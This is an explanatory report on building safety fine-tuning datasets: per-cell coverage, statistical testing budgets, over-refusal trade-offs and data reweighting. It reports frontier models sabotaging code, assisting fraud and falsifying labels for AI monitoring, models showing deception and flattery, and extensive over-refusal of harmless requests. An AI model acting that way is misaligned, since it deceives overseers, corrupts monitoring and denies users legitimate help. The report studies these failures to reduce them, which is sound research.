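Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from experience with the models rather than a controlled comparison, but it covers more situations than the blackmail tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

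In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods and data for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent worked on one failure at a time, so the study gives stronger evidence that a fix holds up on new tests than that it prevents other failures. Anthropic adds that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

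### Whether reasons can replace density

If explanations reliably carried over to new situations, a builder would not need examples close to every request. Knowing the form of a function has a similar benefit. Two exact labels determine a straight line everywhere, whereas a function with only a known Lipschitz constant needs examples throughout its domain. Explanations might have this effect by making the model respond to the ethically relevant features that advice and action share.

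Two labels are enough only if the function is a line. Similarly, training on a principle may not be enough, because a model may not apply the principle in every situation where it is relevant. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name should make no difference. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

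The evidence so far supports using explanations to lower the average failure rate with less data, but it does not establish a bound on the worst case. Kutasov and colleagues say that a failure rate of 0% on their tests is no guarantee across all situations.

A more direct experiment would compare two datasets with the same requests and final decisions, only one of which includes explanations. The datasets should have equal numbers of tokens, because explanations make answers longer. The experimenter would leave several harm categories, languages and styles of phrasing out of both, then add 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples from each omitted group. If explanations can replace dense data, the model trained with them should have a low failure rate in an omitted group from the start, and adding examples should barely reduce it. If the failure rate starts high and falls steeply, the model still needs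 examples from that group.

The experiment would compare models by their highest failure rate among the omitted groups, which takes a fairly large test to measure. With 20 groups, showing with 95% confidence that every failure rate is below 1% takes about 600 prompts per group, or 12,000 in total, with no failures. This would bound only each group's average failure rate. To learn about the worst inputs within a group, the experimenter could also measure how long skilled attackers take to find a failure in each model, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their story classifier.

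## Designing a safety fine-tuning dataset around its worst cases

Most selection experiments vary one choice at a time, but someone building a safety dataset has to make all the choices together. The methods for covering, reweighting and testing data combine into one procedure:

1. State which inputs the model has to handle and how much harm each kind of failure would do.
2. Divide the inputs into cells, such as requests about fraud, in Hindi, inside a role-play.
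3. Collect a minimum number of examples for every cell.
4. Add harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.
5. Train the model, and test every cell on prompts kept apart from the training data.
6. Add examples to the cells with the worst measured failures, retrain, and test again.

This can't bound the error on every input. The aim is a low failure rate in every cell, which is a much cheaper goal.

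The domain depends on the product as well as the model. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may share a base model but need different boundaries within the same topic. Both should answer factual questions about an election, and one or both may have to refuse to write targeted political manipulation. Standard harm categories may not separate these requests. For example, the elections category in the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 covers only false information about electoral systems, so a builder sorting requests with it would have no cell for manipulation.

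### A budget of 20,000 examples

Suppose a builder can collect 20,000 examples and chooses ten areas of harm, five languages and four formats (direct questions, role-play, long documents and long conversations). That makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 cells. The builder collects the examples in three rounds.

| Round | Harmful requests with safe answers | Harmless near neighbours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
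| 1 | 12,000 (60 per cell) | 2,000 (10 per cell) | 14,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 in the worst cells | 500 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 in the cells that are worst by then | 500 | 20,000 |

The floor of 60 ensures that rare cells have enough examples. If a cell accounts for one harmful request in 10,000, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about two examples from it. Sixty random examples from the cell would have a 95% chance of including any given kind of request that makes up 5% of it. Using finer cells would mean fewer examples in each. For instance, splitting every cell by three levels of user expertise would make 600 cells and reduce the floor to 20.

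Quality filtering can leave a cell below the floor without the builder noticing. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed a model to refuse harmful political prompts, kept the answers that a classifier recognised as refusals, and found that 8,009 prompts, or 19.9% of the pool, had no usable answer after one attempt. Dropping those prompts would remove the ones the model is least likely to refuse. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a usable answer. The experiments do not establish which way of filling the gap trains the best model, but a builder should at least count the examples in each cell after filtering.

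### Moving data after a test

After the first round, the builder tests 200 new prompts in each cell. Suppose three clusters of cells do badly. The builder scores each cell by multiplying its failure rate by a severity from 1 to 10, then divides the next 2,500 examples among the cells in proportion to their scores. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Cells | Number of cells | Failure rate | Severity | Score | New examples per cell | Failure rate after retraining |
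|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, in Swahili | 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 | 250 | 6% |
| Weapons, in role-play | 5 | 8% | 10 | 0.8 | 200 | 2% |
| Self-harm, in long conversations | 5 | 5% | 8 | 0.4 | 100 | 5% |

One cell with a 5% failure rate could be bad luck, because if all 200 cells had a true failure rate of 2%, the worst would typically measure about 5%. Five related cells at 5% are unlikely to be a coincidence.

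After retraining, the same rule would put about half of the last 2,500 examples into the self-harm cells. But those cells did not improve with 100 more examples each, so the builder should first read the failures. Annotators may disagree about the right answers, in which case more data will not lower the failure rate (excess loss addresses this problem in group weighting). Or the new examples may not resemble the conversations that go wrong.

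Scoring by rate times severity is a rule of thumb and hasn't been proven optimal. It also assumes that new examples help only the cell they belong to. But weapons examples in English may well help in Spanish too, which is a reason to retest every cell, not only those that received data.

### What it costs to test 200 cells

By the rule of three, about 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that one cell fails less than 1% of the time. With 200 cells, that standard is too loose. A cell that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, so if 20 cells were that bad, one of them would pass on average. To keep the chance that any bad cell passes below 5%, the builder can divide the 5% among the cells. For k cells, a failure rate p to rule out, and an overall error probability α, each cell needs

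$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(k/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

tests with no failures. For k = 200, p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is about 830 tests per cell and 165,000 in all, more than eight times the size of the training set. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, each cell needs about 83,000 tests, for a total of 16.6 million.

The correction adds fairly few examples, because n grows only with the logarithm of k. Most of the total comes from having 200 cells and a low target. A builder can reduce it by setting each cell's target according to severity. If only the 20 weapons cells have to meet the 0.01% standard and the others 1%, the total falls from 16.6 million examples to about 1.8 million.

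Another way to reduce the number of tests is to release the model only if no cell shows any failure. A model with a bad cell would then be released only if that cell passed all its tests by luck, so about 300 tests per cell, or 60,000 in total, are enough for 95% confidence. However, a model that failed 0.1% of the time in every cell, a tenth of the allowed rate, would produce about 60 failures in those tests and be rejected. If the builder then makes small changes and retests until a version passes, each attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

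Even with 830 tests per cell, that model would fail at least once in more than half of the cells. A more practical rule is to run about 1,500 tests per cell, or 300,000 in total, and allow up to three failures in each cell. This gives the same protection against bad cells, and a cell with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about 93% of the time.

AI models can write and judge prompts in these numbers, but the prompts have to be different requests, because ten rewordings of one request are not ten independent tests. The result can also depend on the judge. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two AI judges label the same answers. The judges' measurements of needless refusals were very similar, but their measurements of harmful answers differed substantially. At a target of 0.01%, the choice of judge could easily determine whether a cell passes. These tests also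 don't cover an attacker, who doesn't draw prompts at random from a cell.

### Requests close to the boundary

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary computing question. If every training request containing the word "kill" is paired with a refusal, a model that refuses all requests containing that word fits the data perfectly.

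Examples far from the boundary do little to correct this. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 measures how harmful a request is, and the model should refuse above some threshold. If the lowest-scoring refused request in the dataset is at 0.8 and the highest-scoring answered request is at 0.3, any threshold between them fits the data. Adding a thousand refusals at 0.95 would not narrow that range. Adding one answered request at 0.52 and one refused request at 0.58 would narrow its width from 0.5 to 0.06. For functions with a known Lipschitz constant, the data should be densest where the function can change fastest. The right answer to a request is constant over large regions and changes abruptly at the boundary, so extra density is most useful there.

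López-Ávila and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse political manipulation but still discuss politics. A version trained only on refusals refused 84.8% of the manipulative prompts, up from 9.5%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound risky, up from 2% before training.

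They then tried boundary pairs, each made up of two requests on the same topic with different intents. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless requests from such pairs to a training set built on about 32,400 refusals, roughly the same proportion as in the 20,000-example budget. They tested the versions with and without these requests on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without harmless boundary requests | With them |
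|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common in use, the change is worthwhile as long as a missed refusal is less than about seven times as bad as a needless one. That might be true for political slogans but surely not for weapons. The builder therefore has to set the proportion of harmless neighbours separately for each area of harm and check both error rates each time.

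How the model trains on harmless examples may matter too. In these experiments the model learned to reproduce the refusals, but on harmless requests the training only penalised it for drifting from the original model's output. The source of the answers also mattered in one comparison, where replacing answers written by another model with the model's own checked answers reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% but modestly increased unsafe answers. All of this evidence comes from one topic and mostly one model.

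Harmless requests that look like attacks are another useful kind of neighbour. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects requests that use role-play or a hypothetical framing for an innocent purpose, samples four answers to each, and keeps the request if at least one answer is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter kept 91% of the requests. If every request were equally likely to be refused, only about 0.1% would get four refusals. The filter dropped 9%, so the model refuses some requests nearly every time, and those are the ones removed. A builder should write answers to these requests by hand or get answers from another model.

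### How much models over-refuse now

Over-refusal varies widely between models. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, many of them at least a generation old, on the OR-Bench benchmark. Four of their results show the range.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
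| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe, and both rates were low for Qwen2.5. However, the experiments with boundary pairs show a trade-off within a single model, so a builder who lowers one rate may raise the other.

The averages also hide differences between groups of people. On another benchmark, ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused a prompt in which the user said they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit. A builder can only see such problems by dividing the harmless test prompts into cells as well.

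In commercial systems, many refusals no longer come from the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026), a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts from the harder version of OR-Bench before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Perfect fine-tuning data could therefore remove only about a quarter of those refusals. The study also finds that older over-refusal tests are close to saturated for current models, and that searching answers for phrases typical of refusals is unreliable. This method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% when a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers.

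Anthropic's more capable models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by Claude Fable 5 on its standard safety tests. Yet according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's safeguards routed about 8% of tasks in a general capability index to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the classifiers will still block some harmless uses as a precaution.

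### Signs that the dataset is failing

Failure rates may fall in all 200 cells even though the model has learned little beyond them. Testing on a kind of input left out of training, such as a sixth language, reveals this. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 2% in the trained cells but stays at 10% in the sixth language, more data in the existing cells will probably not help. New prompts from the same generator are a weaker test because they may be near-copies of the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues took their test pairs from an earlier prompt collection, though they had not fully checked it for near-duplicates.

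Over-refusal can rise while every safety measure improves, as it did in their refusals-only run. The builder should measure it after each round and stop adding refusals when it passes a limit set in advance. The average refusal rate isn't enough either, because refusals can also depend on wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested this with five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts meant to be harmless, comparing each refused prompt with similar ones that the model accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for inconsistency with the accepted neighbours, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the method detects refusals by their phrasing and the filters let through some prompts that may not be harmless. Still, two models with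 the same refusal rate may need different data. If a model refuses erratically, it makes sense to add paraphrases of the same request with the same answer.

Some failures will not fit any cell, such as when a user hides a request in a spreadsheet or an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. If reports of such failures keep arriving, the list of cells is wrong and the guarantee covers the wrong domain. Extending the list by one format adds 50 cells, which need 3,000 examples to reach the floor and about 47,000 more tests at the 1% standard.

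Later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) interprets this as a sign that safety training makes only shallow changes. UK AISI lists the speed of this forgetting as an open question and asks whether it has a provable upper bound. Without such a bound, the builder has to retest after every later fine-tuning run. A quick check with 30 prompts per cell takes 6,000 tests and has a 96% chance of detecting any given cell whose failure rate has risen to 10%.

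### Alignment as shaping the data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. Fine-tuning on chosen examples obviously does this, but they argue that training on human preferences or a written constitution also changes the effective distribution of the training data. The data shapes the model's internal structure, which determines what the model does on new inputs.

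Their explanation of how this can go wrong comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same output. Suppose the intended behaviour fits the data best but is complex, and a shortcut fits slightly worse but is simpler. Let Δℓ be the shortcut's extra loss per example and Δλ the extra complexity of the intended behaviour, measured by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. Ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian learning from n examples prefers the shortcut as long as

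$$\frac{n}{\ln n}\;<\;\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

If the shortcut is "refuse anything about this topic", with invented values of Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.001, Bayesian learning favours it until there are about 117,000 examples. The shortcut wrongly refuses harmless requests near the boundary, so including more of these requests raises Δℓ. At Δℓ = 0.01, about 9,100 examples are enough to favour the intended behaviour, well within a budget of 20,000. This is a second argument for including boundary examples, but a loose one, because ordinary training is not Bayesian learning and nobody has measured these quantities for a safety dataset.

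Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to be enough. They reply that engineers also built steam engines without much theory, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents. The second is that the link from data to behaviour may be too complicated to understand, and they concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. More immediately, data is not the only thing that matters. The learning rate also affected safety in the DataRx experiments, and most of Opus 5's refusals on the harder benchmark came from a classifier. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine part of the data it sees.

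### Computing a dataset from a specification

The 20,000-example procedure finds a good mixture by repeated testing. UK AISI asks whether one could compute it instead. A "data distribution compiler" would take a specification of the properties a model should have and return a dataset that produces them. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on the question when it wrote its agenda.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a method. They first measure how much each behaviour would change if a given training example counted for slightly more, and collect these sensitivities in a matrix χ. A small change dh in the examples' weights then changes the measured behaviours by

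$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

To get a desired change dμ, they invert the relation and choose the smallest dh that achieves it. For example, suppose one behaviour has sensitivities of 2, 1 and −2 to the weights of three training examples. To raise the behaviour by 0.9, the smallest change is to increase the first two weights by 0.2 and 0.1 and reduce the third by 0.2, since 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 0.9.

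They tested the idea on small networks that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut that only counts opening and closing brackets. On strings where the two rules disagree, 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy. Adding strings chosen to favour the shortcut lowered this to 0.4%, while adding strings chosen to favour the correct rule instead raised it to 50%. The second change was expected to make the shortcut more complex, but it raised accuracy by making the correct rule simpler. The theory assumes tiny changes to the data, smaller than those made in practice.

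Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. They aimed to improve accuracy on comparisons where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, at the expense of comparisons where the better answer does. They computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs from this goal and retrained the model. Accuracy on the first kind of comparison rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights also worked on a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

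Reweighting had a serious side effect. On prompts that a model should answer, it reduced how often the reward model scored a long answer above a shorter rejected response, typically a refusal, from 96.3% to 52.2%. A model trained on these scores could easily learn to over-refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs. A more detailed specification, with 15 measurements instead of three, improved overall accuracy on the main benchmark by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on another.

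For the safety dataset, the specification would consist of 200 failure rates and at least as many over-refusal rates. Moving examples to the worst cells by hand assumes that each example affects only its own cell. Measuring χ would replace that assumption with estimates of how examples affect other cells, including how much each refusal adds to over-refusal nearby. But χ would still describe average losses on chosen test prompts, so the compiler would not account for any behaviour that the specification left out.
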